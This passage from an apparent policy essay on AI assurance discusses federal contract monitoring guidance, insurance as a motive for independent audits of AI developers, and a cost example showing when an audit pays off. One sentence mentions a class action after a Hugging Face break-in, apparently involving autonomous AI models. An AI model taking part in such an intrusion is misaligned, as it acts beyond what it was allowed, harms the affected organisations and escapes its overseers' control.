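In April 2025 guidance, the White House budget office told federal agencies to include terms for regular monitoring in AI contracts and to require notice before a supplier adds new AI features. An assurer could use these notices to trigger a review. The guidance does not require an outside audit of the developer, but an agency could require one in the same contract.

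Insurance becomes a stronger incentive as developers face more claims. Duball reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, two organisations filed a class action against OpenAI, arguing that the models' autonomy is no defence. Anthropic warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its share offering. A company that expects such claims will want insurance, and an insurer has good reason to want an independent view of the company before setting a price.

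The insurance discount would have to be large to pay for an audit by itself. Suppose an insurer charges a developer $2 million a year, or $1.2 million with a good audit. If the audit costs $1 million, the developer would lose $200,000 by having it. The developer would have a much stronger reason to agree to an audit if insurers refused to cover it without one, or if the same audit also met the requirements of Illinois and several large customers.

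Insurers also care only about losses they have agreed to pay. If a policy pays at most $50 million, an accident that does $10 billion of damage costs the insurer no more than one that does $50 million. The insurer's auditor would sensibly concentrate on frequent, moderately expensive failures, such as leaked customer data. Someone else would have to insist on examining the risk of the rare disasters that the frontier laws mainly address.
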